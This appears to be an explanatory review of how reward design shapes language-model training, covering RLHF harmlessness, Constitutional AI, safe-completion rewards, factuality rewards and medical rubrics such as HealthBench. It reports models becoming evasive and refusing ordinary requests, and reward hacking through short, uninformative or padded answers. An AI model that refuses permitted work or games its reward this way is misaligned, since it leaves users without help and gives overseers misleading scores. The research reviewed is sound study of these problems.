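*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an early assistant on two kinds of human judgement. For helpfulness, crowd workers asked the model for help with a task and chose the better of two responses at each step. For harmlessness, the workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. A second model, called a preference model, learned to predict these choices, and its predictions became the reward.

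Many early assistants gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question. If a user expressed the slightest displeasure, the assistants recommended therapy or other professional help. Bai and colleagues say this "greatly limited" the models' usefulness.

Their explanation resembles the derivation. The model could probably get a very good score on a provocative question just by writing something like "I can't answer that". To do so it had to recognise risky questions, which is easier than learning to be helpful. The workers had also picked out the worse response each time, so the data contained many examples of what to avoid but few of excellent replies. Bai and colleagues wanted the model to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. They called this "hostage negotiation", but the model had almost no examples of it to learn from beyond the first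 exchange of a conversation.

The scores during training fit this account. The assistant's harmlessness scores rose to the top of the preference model's range for the human comparison data, while its helpfulness scores stayed in the ordinary range. Preference models trained only on helpfulness data or only on harmlessness data did much worse than chance at predicting people's choices in the other set. Rewarding harmlessness alone would therefore have favoured less helpful answers.

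The reward already included helpfulness, but evidently not enough to prevent this. The researchers partly solved the problem by training the assistant on a larger share of ordinary requests for help.

The assistant's training differed from error scoring in two ways. First, the reward came from a model of human preferences between two responses, not from adding up penalties for errors marked by type. Such a model could in principle score a thoughtful refusal above a curt one. Second, the assistant's evasions were responses to a kind of question, whereas the derivation is about single claims within an answer. An assistant that refuses to discuss a sensitive subject may still write a detailed essay on harbours. In both cases, though, the scorer lowered the score for bad content and, on the questions concerned, raised it little for good content.

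### Judges who mark down evasion

Anthropic's next attempt changed both the training and the instructions to human judges. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests but always engage with the user and explain its objections. They attributed the earlier assistant's evasiveness to the data, because crowd workers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful questions. After an objectionable question, the earlier assistant could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation.

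In the new method, a model criticised and revised its own harmful answers using a short list of written principles. Training on the revisions produced a first version of the assistant. A model then compared pairs of answers using 16 principles, such as choosing what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. The preference model learned from about 183,000 of these comparisons for harmlessness and 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness.

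Bai and colleagues report that the resulting assistant was "virtually never evasive". Crowd workers also judged it significantly more harmless than the assistants trained on human feedback. But the researchers had told these workers to prefer the less evasive answer when two answers were equally harmless, which gave the new assistant an advantage it would not have had in earlier tests.

The change of instructions also affected the older kind of assistant. Its harmlessness rating fell late in training, and the researchers suspect that it was becoming more evasive and that the workers now marked it down for this. If so, the preference model was still rewarding evasiveness after the workers had begun to penalise it.

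Explanations of refusals can also become formulaic. When Bai and colleagues trained the new assistant for too long, it sometimes became overly harsh, or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to provocative questions. The researchers had the impression, which they did not present as a measurement, that rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory or excessive reactions helped.

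### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

OpenAI later made helpfulness a condition of earning any reward. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. OpenAI's earlier models had learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend, which made them sensitive to wording. For example, o3 gave full details for setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

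Under the new method, one scorer rates how safe the answer is, from 0 to 1, and another rates how helpful it is on the same scale. The reward is:

reward = helpfulness × safety

An answer can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal clearly and offering safe alternatives. The table uses invented scores to show the reward for four answers to a risky request.

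| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| A refusal with reasons and useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| A full answer with some risky detail | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| A full answer with dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

If the two scores were added instead of multiplied, the bare refusal would get 1.1 and the dangerous answer 1.0, so a model could do fairly well by scoring high on only one of them. With multiplication, a perfectly safe answer that helps nobody scores zero. Helpfulness also cannot make up for a serious violation, which avoids the problem with uncapped kudos in the medicine leaflet.

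Multiplying helpfulness by safety also makes the acceptable risk of an extra detail depend on how helpful the answer already is. A detail that raises helpfulness from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the reward only if safety stays above 0.89, while one that raises it from 0.2 to 0.3 does so as long as safety stays above 0.67. The model can therefore take more risk and still gain reward when its answer is nearly useless. This could be dangerous if the model had no safe way of helping, but the credit for alternatives gives it one.

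Yuan and colleagues compared the method with refusal training in two pairs of models. One was a controlled pair of models similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, meant to differ only in their safety training. The other was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways. Three to five people judged each pair of answers to 2,000 real user prompts about illicit behaviour, some of which were harmless. The judges didn't know which model had written which answer and didn't see OpenAI's safety policy.

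| Models compared | Safety training | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair | Safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Refusal | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Safe completion | 90% | 56% |

The remaining comparisons for helpfulness were ties. The controlled pair is the better evidence, and it shows a clear gain in helpfulness with no loss of safety. But OpenAI changed both the reward and the examples that the model imitated before this stage, so we don't know how much of the gain came from multiplying the two scores.

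On about 9,000 prompts, an automatic grader rated the helpfulness of safe answers from 1 to 4. For malicious requests, the controlled model with the new training gained more than a point, partly because the scale gives a bare refusal 1 and a reply with general safety advice 2. For harmless and ambiguous requests, the gains were small but statistically significant. Refusal training had evidently reduced helpfulness mostly on requests that the model shouldn't fully answer, and much less on ordinary ones.

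The unsafe answers that remained were less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or serious harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. Because this compares two production models, the difference can't be attributed to the safety training alone.

### Counting refusals in 2026

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of work on training models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. Its own method adjusts a model's internal activity while the model is answering, and is meant to keep the refusal but make it more constructive.

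It is harder to establish whether current models still refuse too much. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests 19 models on prompts about biological research, some based on ordinary drug targets and others on proteins linked to pathogens. Developers now compete on how rarely their models refuse harmless requests, but according to *RefusalBench*, they have no shared evidence for their claims about scientific tasks.

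The benchmark's subtitle states that refusal rate "misranks" the leading models on such prompts. Refusal rate is easy to misread because a model can lower it by answering dangerous questions as well as harmless ones. It also counts any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even one too vague for a biologist to use.

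## Training long answers to be factually accurate

If a score only penalises errors, a model can raise it by leaving claims out. Researchers who train models for factual accuracy therefore also reward other qualities, such as error-free sentences, completeness, relevance or the number of claims. Their results differ. In some experiments the models wrote much less, while in others they made more true claims but often strayed from the question.

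### Points for every clean sentence

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained T5-large, a small model even for its time, to answer ambiguous questions using background passages. Human reference answers averaged about 65 words. Crowd workers marked three kinds of fault in the model's answers: parts of sentences that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent; sentences with false or unverifiable facts; and information missing from the whole answer. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind.

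The method began with a list of errors, but the reward also added points for text without them. The relevance model gave +1 to each part of a sentence without a fault and −1 to each part with one, and the factuality model scored whole sentences similarly. The relevance scores had a weight of 0.3 and the factuality scores a weight of 0.5, so a sentence with two relevant parts earned 1.1 points if it was true and 0.1 if it was false. The third model scored the completeness of the whole answer, with a weight of 0.3.

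Each clean segment raised the score by as much as a faulty one lowered it, so adding a segment raised the expected score if it was more than 50% likely to be clean. Even so, Wu and colleagues found that a higher weight on relevance made the answers shorter. The table shows three settings of the relevance weight, with the other two weights unchanged.

| Weight on relevance | Average length | Segments rated relevant | Sentences rated factual | Completeness score |
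|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 74.9 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 |
| 0.3 | 98.7 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |
| 0.2 | 109.6 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 |

The relevance ratings may explain this. At the middle setting, barely half of the segments counted as relevant, so the average relevance reward per segment was close to zero. Background details probably scored below average and lost points, and a higher weight increased that penalty. The researchers similarly think that the relevance reward encouraged direct answers and discouraged the model from drawing on the passages.

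The longest answers were also the most factual, which is unusual. This is probably because the model could copy from the passages, so adding sentences carried little risk of error. A model that answers from memory can't do this. The ratings in the table come from the same reward models that guided the training, so they may overstate the real improvement.

Wu and colleagues then removed one reward at a time. Without the relevance reward, the average answer length rose from 102 to 179 because the model copied large parts of the passages. Without the factuality reward, it fell to 78, and the model gave direct answers with many invented facts. Without the completeness reward, it was 94, close to the model's 97 before this training, and the answers were concise and factual but left out relevant information. They didn't get even shorter, presumably because the model was still rewarded for sentences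 without errors.

### How factuality scores treat short answers

To train a model that answers from memory, researchers need an automatic way to check its claims. FActScore, a measure from 2023, splits a text into small factual claims and checks each one against Wikipedia. The score is factual precision, the share of claims that are supported, so an answer whose only claim is supported can score 100%. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* that training for precision without considering coverage often leads models to favour cautious answers.

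A later measure, F1@K, also takes account of how much an answer contains. K is the number of supported claims that a good answer should have. The formulas are:

recall = supported claims ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If K is 64, an answer whose single claim is supported scores 3%, while an answer with 40 supported claims out of 50 scores 70%. An answer with no supported claims scores zero, and supported claims beyond the 64th do not increase recall.

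F1@K penalizes very short answers, but it counts all supported claims equally, whether or not they are relevant. An essay on why the harbour town declined could reach 64 supported claims with true statements about the biology of herring.

### True statements that miss the question

That is roughly what happened in a study first released in 2025 and revised in July 2026. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering. An answer in the wrong format scored −1. Every other answer received:

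reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

T is the number of factual claims in the answer, and F is the number that evidence supports. The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The second term rewards detail, but each further claim adds less than the one before. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise; it is meant to keep answers relevant and helpful. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count.

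The researchers counted claims with VeriScore, which extracts them from an answer and checks each against Google search results. They cut its running time from about two minutes per answer to less than five seconds, fast enough to score answers during training. The original Llama model judged relevance. For the final evaluation, they used the standard version of VeriScore and had GPT-4o compare the trained model's answers with the original model's.

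They needed the relevance term because of answers like one from their early experiments. Asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work. It then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

The table shows the effect of different combinations, averaged over six sets of questions: LongFact, FAVA, AlpacaFact, Biography and the hard parts of Factory and FactBench. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won against the original model.

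| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

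Rewarding precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points and increased the number of supported claims, but GPT-4o usually preferred the original model's answers. Adding the detail reward improved both measures further and lowered the win rate against the original model to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues found that these answers included general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. Models trained on rubrics can pad their answers in a similar way.

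Rewarding precision and relevance, but not detail, produced the best win rate. The researchers chose this combination for their main model, so λ, the weight on detail, is zero there, although they present detail as one of the reward's three parts. They also consider a small detail reward reasonable for people who want fuller answers.

The detail reward had a surprisingly large effect for its size. With λ at 0.01, going from 30 supported claims to 38 adds only about 0.002 points to the reward. Chen and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, so chance may account for some of the differences between rows.

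The win rates also need some caution. No people checked the answers, and a model trained to win comparisons with a reference answer should do well in a similar comparison, even with a different judge. The win rate averages 54.4%, but ranges from 65.2% on LongFact to 47.1% on the hard Factory questions. Still, the drop to 36.9% is large, and the researchers' own reading of the answers supports it.

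### A reward that one false claim wipes out

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a much stricter reward in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, and answers became shorter. A long answer earned 1 point if evidence supported every claim in it and 0 otherwise. It lost 0.2 points for formatting faults and up to 0.2 for containing too little information. An answer that was sufficient but had no extra detail lost the full 0.2, while a detailed, comprehensive answer lost nothing.

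A bare answer without errors thus scored 0.8 and a rich one scored 1, but a rich answer with one unsupported claim scored 0. Whether the extra detail was worth the risk depended on how reliable the model was. Suppose a bare answer has five claims, a rich one has fifteen, and errors are independent. If each claim is 95% likely to be right, the expected reward is 0.57 for the bare answer and 0.46 for the rich one. At 99%, the rich answer has the higher expected reward, 0.86 compared with 0.75.

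Wang and colleagues trained two small models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, and tested them on three sets of questions that need long answers. Facts Grounding questions are answered from a document, FActScore questions call for biographies, and LongFact questions cover a wide range of subjects. The table shows each figure before and after training. The last column is the product of the first two.

| Model and test | Claims per answer | Share supported | Supported claims per answer |
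|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, Facts Grounding | 14.2 → 5.4 | 85.2% → 94.0% | 12.1 → 5.1 |
| MiMo-7B, FActScore | 19.7 → 11.3 | 19.1% → 27.2% | 3.8 → 3.1 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 23.3 → 15.9 | 84.7% → 91.2% | 19.7 → 14.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, Facts Grounding | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, FActScore | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 |

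The shorter answers were more accurate in every case, but in five of the six they also contained fewer supported claims. The loss was greatest on Facts Grounding, where MiMo-7B dropped more than half of its supported claims and gained less than nine points of precision. The exception was Qwen3-4B on biographies. Most of its claims had been wrong before training, and afterwards it made half as many claims but a greater number of supported ones.

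Some of the lost claims result from refusals. The trained Qwen3-4B models refused about 30% of the biography questions. A refusal contains no claims, and the researchers counted it as fully correct. The share of fully correct biographies rose from 5.0% to 44.2%, but refusals may account for roughly 30 points of the 44.2%. If the average number of claims also counts refusals as zero, the biographies the models did write averaged about 11 claims, compared with 16.6 before training.

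Wang and colleagues describe the brief, uninformative answers as reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving the quality it is meant to measure. This seems right for Facts Grounding, where the model was given the document. It is less clearly right for biographies of obscure people, since a reader may be better off with an honest refusal than with a page that is 70% wrong.

### Attempts to restore the missing claims

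Wang and colleagues tried two other ways of encouraging detail. In the first, a judge compared the model's answer with one from before training, and the model earned a point if its answer was better and more informative. The judge was supposed to ignore accuracy. This method barely increased the number of claims in the model's answers. The researchers suspect that the older, longer answers contained so many false statements that the judge kept choosing the shorter, more accurate ones. If so, the model could earn the point without adding detail.

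The relevance reward in Chen and colleagues' study also compared the model's answer with another model's, and it didn't add detail either. Supported claims fell from 30.0 to 29.0 when they added it to the precision reward. A judge that picks the better of two answers can protect relevance but evidently doesn't push a model to include more.

The second method scored an answer by dividing its number of claims by the number in the older answer, up to a maximum of 1. If the older answer had 20 claims, each claim up to the twentieth raised this score by 0.05. The answers became longer late in training, but this version had the lowest accuracy on all three tests. The formula counts claims whether or not they are supported. When it is combined with an all-or-nothing accuracy score, an answer that already contains one false claim has no accuracy points left to lose, so adding more claims, even false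 ones, can still raise its total score.

Li and colleagues tested a similar method on a version of Qwen2.5-14B that had learned to reason from a larger model's outputs. They trained it once with FActScore alone as the reward and once with an added reward for the number of claims. The table shows recall and then precision on three tests. K is 32 for LongWiki, which uses questions written from Wikipedia articles, and 64 for the other two.

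| Training | LongWiki | LongFact | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% / 53.2% | 40.3% / 76.0% | 13.8% / 28.6% |
| FActScore | 47.2% / 64.7% | 40.6% / 78.0% | 14.3% / 35.1% |
| FActScore and number of claims | 61.6% / 56.8% | 65.2% / 75.7% | 21.3% / 36.1% |

Here the reward for more claims worked well. Recall was between 7 and nearly 25 points higher than with FActScore alone. Precision fell by about 8 points on LongWiki and 2 on LongFact, and rose slightly on Factory. The loss of precision may have been smaller than in Wang and colleagues' experiment because FActScore is the share of claims that are supported, so each additional false claim lowers it, even in an answer that already has some.

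Chen and colleagues rewarded only supported claims, and adding their detail reward to a reward for precision alone didn't reduce accuracy, but it did make answers less relevant. More detail lowered the win rate of Chen's models, whereas Li and colleagues' reward for more claims raised the win rate on LongFact from 29.6% to 70.3%. The judges' instructions may explain the difference, since GPT-4.1 compared Li's answers for factuality and comprehensiveness, while GPT-4o compared Chen's for how well they followed the user's instructions. A long answer full of loosely related facts could do well in the first comparison and badly in the second.

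A more targeted remedy is to penalise short wrong answers instead of rewarding length. Gulhane and Indurthi (2025), in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, found that answers got shorter when they trained a model on questions about images, many of them mathematical. They penalised an answer for being short only if it was wrong and shorter than the shortest correct answer to the same question, which kept the length stable. This method requires answers to be clearly right or wrong, but long factual answers are usually only partly right.

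### Why answers shrank in one study and not the other

The two main studies partly agree. Under the precision reward alone, Chen and colleagues' model also made fewer claims in total, going from 45.6 per answer to 40.1. But its supported claims increased, whereas those of Wang and colleagues' models mostly decreased. On LongFact, which both studies used, Chen's main model went from 36.8 supported claims to 37.2, while Wang's two models each lost five or six. The choice of test questions therefore can't explain the whole difference.

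The shape of the reward is a likely explanation. If 45% of a model's claims are supported, it can easily raise that share by adding a safer claim, whereas under an all-or-nothing reward any uncertain addition counts against it.

Chen and colleagues add 1 to the number of claims in the denominator, which also favours longer answers. With F ÷ (T + 1), an answer whose only claim is supported scores 0.5, and one with thirty claims, all supported, scores 0.97. This discourages very short answers but hardly matters at the lengths their models wrote. If 30 of 40 claims are supported, another claim raises the expected score if it is more than 73% likely to be right, compared with 75% without the added 1.

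Direct comparisons suggest that the shape of the reward matters less than this reasoning implies. Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the share of supported claims instead of all-or-nothing accuracy. They report that this slightly improved precision and changed little else, but they don't say how many claims the answers had.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Only Say What You Know*. They trained four models with a graded VeriScore reward, modelled on Chen's, and with a binary reward that used retrieved evidence. The table gives each model's average score on five tests, using a measure similar to F1@K.

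| Model | Before training | Graded reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.60 | 59.93 | 59.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.63 | 65.16 | 65.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.49 | 69.15 | 68.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.51 | 67.95 | 68.10 |

For each model, the two rewards gave nearly the same result. The differences between models were much larger, and they fit the disagreement well. Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Chen and colleagues trained, gained more than six points under either reward. Qwen3-4B, one of the two that Wang and colleagues trained, scored slightly lower after training. Its answers probably became more precise but lost about as much in coverage, though the combined score doesn't separate the two. Llama was also first trained to reason, which may have left it with more room to improve. The binary reward may not match Wang's.

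Answer length at the start of training could be part of the reason. Chen and colleagues first had their model write ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions and imitate the most precise one. This cut the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5. They then trained the model on the reward, and its answers grew quickly before levelling off. Comparing the trained model only with the original doesn't show this drop and recovery. Wang's models went straight to training on the reward, so they started from their usual, longer answers.

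Li and colleagues' results give this explanation some support. Training on FActScore cut LongWiki recall from 66.1% to 53.2% when they started from the original Qwen2.5-14B, but only from 50.3% to 47.2% when they started from the version that gave shorter answers. On LongFact, however, recall rose slightly from both starting points.

The kind of question matters too. In another experiment, Li and colleagues used an average of estimated truthfulness as the only factual reward, again starting from the original model. Recall fell from 66.1% to 36.9% on LongWiki, but rose from 61.4% to 63.3% on LongFact and from 23.9% to 24.3% on Factory. All three tests used the same reward and trained model, so the difference can only come from the questions or the scoring. The paper describes FActScore rewards as consistently sacrificing recall for precision, but its figures show this only for LongWiki.

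Readers may not have been better off even where recall held up. The truthfulness reward produced win rates of 36.8% on LongFact and 15.3% on Factory. Chen's models had similar losses when trained for precision alone. Irrelevant facts are a possible cause, though Li and colleagues don't examine this.

The rest of the training probably contributed too. Wang and colleagues also trained their models on short questions, including mathematical problems with no solution, and gave them a small reward for saying "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer. The researchers believe that the resulting caution spread to long answers. This caution may depend on the prompt, however. When the researchers included the instruction to say "I don't know" in only half of the training prompts and left it out of the test, the model recognised none of the unanswerable questions.

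Chen and colleagues also kept a penalty for drift from the starting model, which would discourage large changes in length, while Wang and colleagues removed theirs. But Li and colleagues also trained without this penalty, and their model's answers kept their supported claims on two of the three tests. Wang and colleagues' deduction for thin answers can't have caused the shrinkage, since it favored fuller answers. At 0.2 points, the deduction was probably too small to outweigh the risk of losing everything.

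The best-supported explanations are the starting model and the kind of question. Differences in refusals and preliminary training are also plausible explanations, but they are untested. Separating these causes would require training the same model on the same questions with each reward, then counting supported claims with refusals excluded.

### Deciding which claims to keep

An answer can lose claims without getting worse, as Qwen3-4B's biographies showed. The effect depends on whether the model drops false claims or true ones. Li and colleagues tried to influence which claims the model dropped by using a checklist for each question. They had the original model answer each question eight times, checked its claims against Wikipedia, and kept the important ones that were supported, about 11 per question for the 14-billion-parameter model. An answer earned points for covering the list, for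 getting the listed facts right, and for the estimated truthfulness of all its claims.

With the best weights, both recall and precision rose on all three tests. On LongFact, recall went from 61.4% to 77.6% and precision from 68.5% to 70.4%. Training for truthfulness alone had raised precision much more, to 79.3%, so the fuller answers had lower precision.

Nobody has a list of what a good essay should contain. The checklist partly solves this problem, but it includes only facts that the model stated in at least one of its eight attempts. If no attempt mentioned the bank failure in the harbour town, an essay that explained it would earn no coverage points for doing so.

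Luo and colleagues trained models to judge their own claims before including them. They checked each step of a model's reasoning with VeriScore and labelled it reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the answer to remove or soften claims that came from unreliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. The models learned to produce both the labels and the more selective answers.

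This method beat the graded and binary rewards on average for all four models in the table, scoring from 63.2 to 73.1. Training the same models to abstain when they were likely to be wrong gave scores of 24.2 to 44.2. An answer with no supported claims scores zero under this measure, whereas Wang and colleagues counted it as fully correct.

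## Rubrics that award and remove points: HealthBench and Rubrics as Rewards

Li and colleagues' checklists could only reward facts that the model had already stated in one of its own attempts. A rubric written by an expert or a stronger model can include requirements beyond those facts, and it can also deduct points for faults. Two schemes from 2025 use such rubrics to both award and deduct points. HealthBench is OpenAI's test of medical answers, and Rubrics as Rewards is a training method from the data company Scale AI.

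### What the physicians wrote

According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, 262 physicians across 60 countries developed 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations. Most criteria apply to a single conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used a subset of 3,474 conversations, in which the median rubric had 12 criteria. About 70% of the criteria in this subset described content an answer should include, and the rest described content it should avoid.

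Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A language model decides whether the answer meets it, and the score for the conversation is:

score = (points for positive criteria met − points for negative criteria met) ÷ total positive points

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example from their company's medical assistant. A clinician asks about a haemophilia patient who is still bleeding after treatment and whose blood pressure is falling. An answer earns 10 points if its first two sentences tell the clinician to call for emergency help, and loses 10 if it never does. It can also earn 7 for mentioning intravenous fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. The assistant mentioned fluids but gave no dose and didn't say to call for help. It earned 7 points and lost 10, out of a possible 25, so its score on these four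 criteria was (7 − 10) ÷ 25, or −0.12.

Descriptions of HealthBench differ on how it treats negative scores. Ravichandran and colleagues' code raises any negative score to 0. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the official protocol as keeping negative scores and limiting only the final average to the range from 0 to 1. If a model scores −0.12 on one conversation and 0.80 on another, its average is 0.40 under the first rule and 0.34 under the second, because the second lets a harmful answer offset some of the credit for good ones. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes the second rule for a later version, HealthBench Professional, which also adjusts each score for the length of the answer.

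### Rubrics written by a model

Physicians' time is expensive, so *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. GPT-4o or o3-mini read each question with a reference answer and wrote an average of 7.5 items, each belonging to one of four classes.

| Class | What it covers | Weight in the written rubric | Weight in training |
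|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | Facts or safety checks that the answer must have | 5 | 1.0 |
| Important | Key reasoning or completeness | 3 to 4 | 0.7 |
| Optional | Extra depth or helpful style | 1 to 2 | 0.3 |
| Pitfall | Common mistakes or omissions | −1 or −2 | 0.9 |

The last column shows the weights that Gunjal and colleagues assigned by hand when they turned the rubrics into a reward. The weight of pitfalls changed the most. In the written rubric, a pitfall subtracts at most two fifths as many points as an essential item adds, but in training it has nine tenths the weight of an essential item. The researchers also reworded pitfalls as things the answer avoids, so an answer without the fault gains 0.9.

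These weights apply to what Gunjal and colleagues call explicit aggregation. A judge model marks each item as met or not met, and the reward is the weight of the items met divided by the total weight. In implicit aggregation, the judge receives the answer together with the whole rubric and gives a single holistic rating from 1 to 10.

Gunjal and colleagues used both methods to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. Compared with training on a 1-to-10 rating without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

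A second experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. All the rubric rows use implicit aggregation.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
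| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric added about 8 points when the judge had no reference answer and about 4 when it had one. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method significantly beat ratings against a reference answer, but the gap in their table is only 0.3 points. The more useful finding is probably that model-written rubrics did as well as the physicians', as long as the model saw a good answer first.

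### One rubric, two formulas

Gunjal and colleagues' rewording of pitfalls changes how the arithmetic treats a fault. HealthBench subtracts points when a fault occurs, whereas the reworded rubric grants points when it doesn't. An invented rubric for the question about the damp basement shows the difference:

- +5 for a way to tell condensation from water coming through the wall
- +3 for a remedy for each cause
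- +2 for mentioning ventilation
- −3 for recommending that the owner seal the wall before finding the cause
- −2 for claiming that damp always means a leaking pipe

The first formula divides the net points by the 10 positive points available. The second adds the weight of each fault the answer avoids to the positive points it earns, then divides the sum by all 15 points. The bland answer in the table mentions ventilation and contains no faults. The rich answer meets all three positive items but tells the owner to seal the wall first.

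| Answer | Subtract when a fault occurs | Grant points when a fault is avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 ÷ 10 = 0 | 5 ÷ 15 = 0.33 |
| Bland and correct | 2 ÷ 10 = 0.20 | 7 ÷ 15 = 0.47 |
| Rich with one fault | 7 ÷ 10 = 0.70 | 12 ÷ 15 = 0.80 |

An empty answer commits no faults, so it gets a third of the points under the second formula. If the rubric had only the two negative items, the empty answer would score 5 out of 5, as a blank page does under deduction-only schemes. The first formula would be undefined, because it divides by the total positive points, which would be zero.

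The two formulas rank the answers in the same order, because for any one rubric the second score is a fixed linear function of the first. With the numbers used here, it is (10 × the first score + 5) / 15. Most studies of rubric rewards train with GRPO, which has the model write several answers to the same prompt and measures how far each one's reward lies above or below the group's average, in units of the group's spread. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change this measure. If nothing else were in the reward, a model would therefore learn the same from either column, and the 0.33 for saying nothing would do no harm.

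The choice does matter when a scorer raises negative results to zero. An answer that only tells the owner to seal the wall would score −0.30 under the first formula. Raising that score to zero ties it with the empty answer, so training doesn't reward silence over bad advice.

The choice of formula also matters when the reward has other parts. Suppose a developer adds a brevity bonus that gives 0.15 to an empty answer and nothing to the other two. The bland answer still beats the empty one by 0.05 under the first formula, but it loses under the second, where its lead before the bonus was only 0.13.

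The choice of formula also affects averages over many prompts. A model that never answers gets 0 on every ordinary rubric under the first formula. Under the second, its average depends on how much of each rubric's weight is negative, so scores are hard to compare across rubrics with different mixes of positive and negative weight.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) corrects for this by subtracting the weight of the items satisfied by default, then dividing by the remaining weight. In the basement example, the rich answer gets (12 − 5) ÷ 10, or 0.70, and the empty answer gets 0, as under the first formula.

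Papers use both formulas. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls the first, with a floor at zero, the standard choice. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) defines its reward by the second, and *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses the second for the baseline it tries to improve on. *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps negative weights and scales scores from −1 to 1.

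The formulas are easy to mix up. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes HealthBench's scoring as credit for meeting positive criteria and avoiding negative ones, divided by the total weight of the positive criteria alone. Taken literally, this formula would give the rich basement answer 12 ÷ 10, or 120%, despite its fault.

Under both formulas, strengths can make up for a serious fault, as they could with uncapped kudos. The rich answer scores well even though sealing the wall first could trap the water. *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for questions about images, instead cancels the credit from the positive items when a pitfall is confirmed. This veto is sensible for a wrong dose of medicine but harsh for a small mistake.

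### Credit that works as a deduction, and the reverse

A rubric item works as a deduction if an empty answer would pass it, because the item can then only penalise what a writer adds. If an empty answer would fail, the item works as credit, because the writer has to supply something to pass. This test is more informative than the plus or minus sign in front of the item, which is a poor guide to what the item rewards.

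By this test, some items that award points are deductions. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a medical rubric that gives 3 points if the answer "avoids incorrect primary diagnosis". A blank answer would earn all 3 points because it contains no wrong diagnosis. Subtracting 3 points for a wrong diagnosis instead would produce the same difference in score between answers with and without one.

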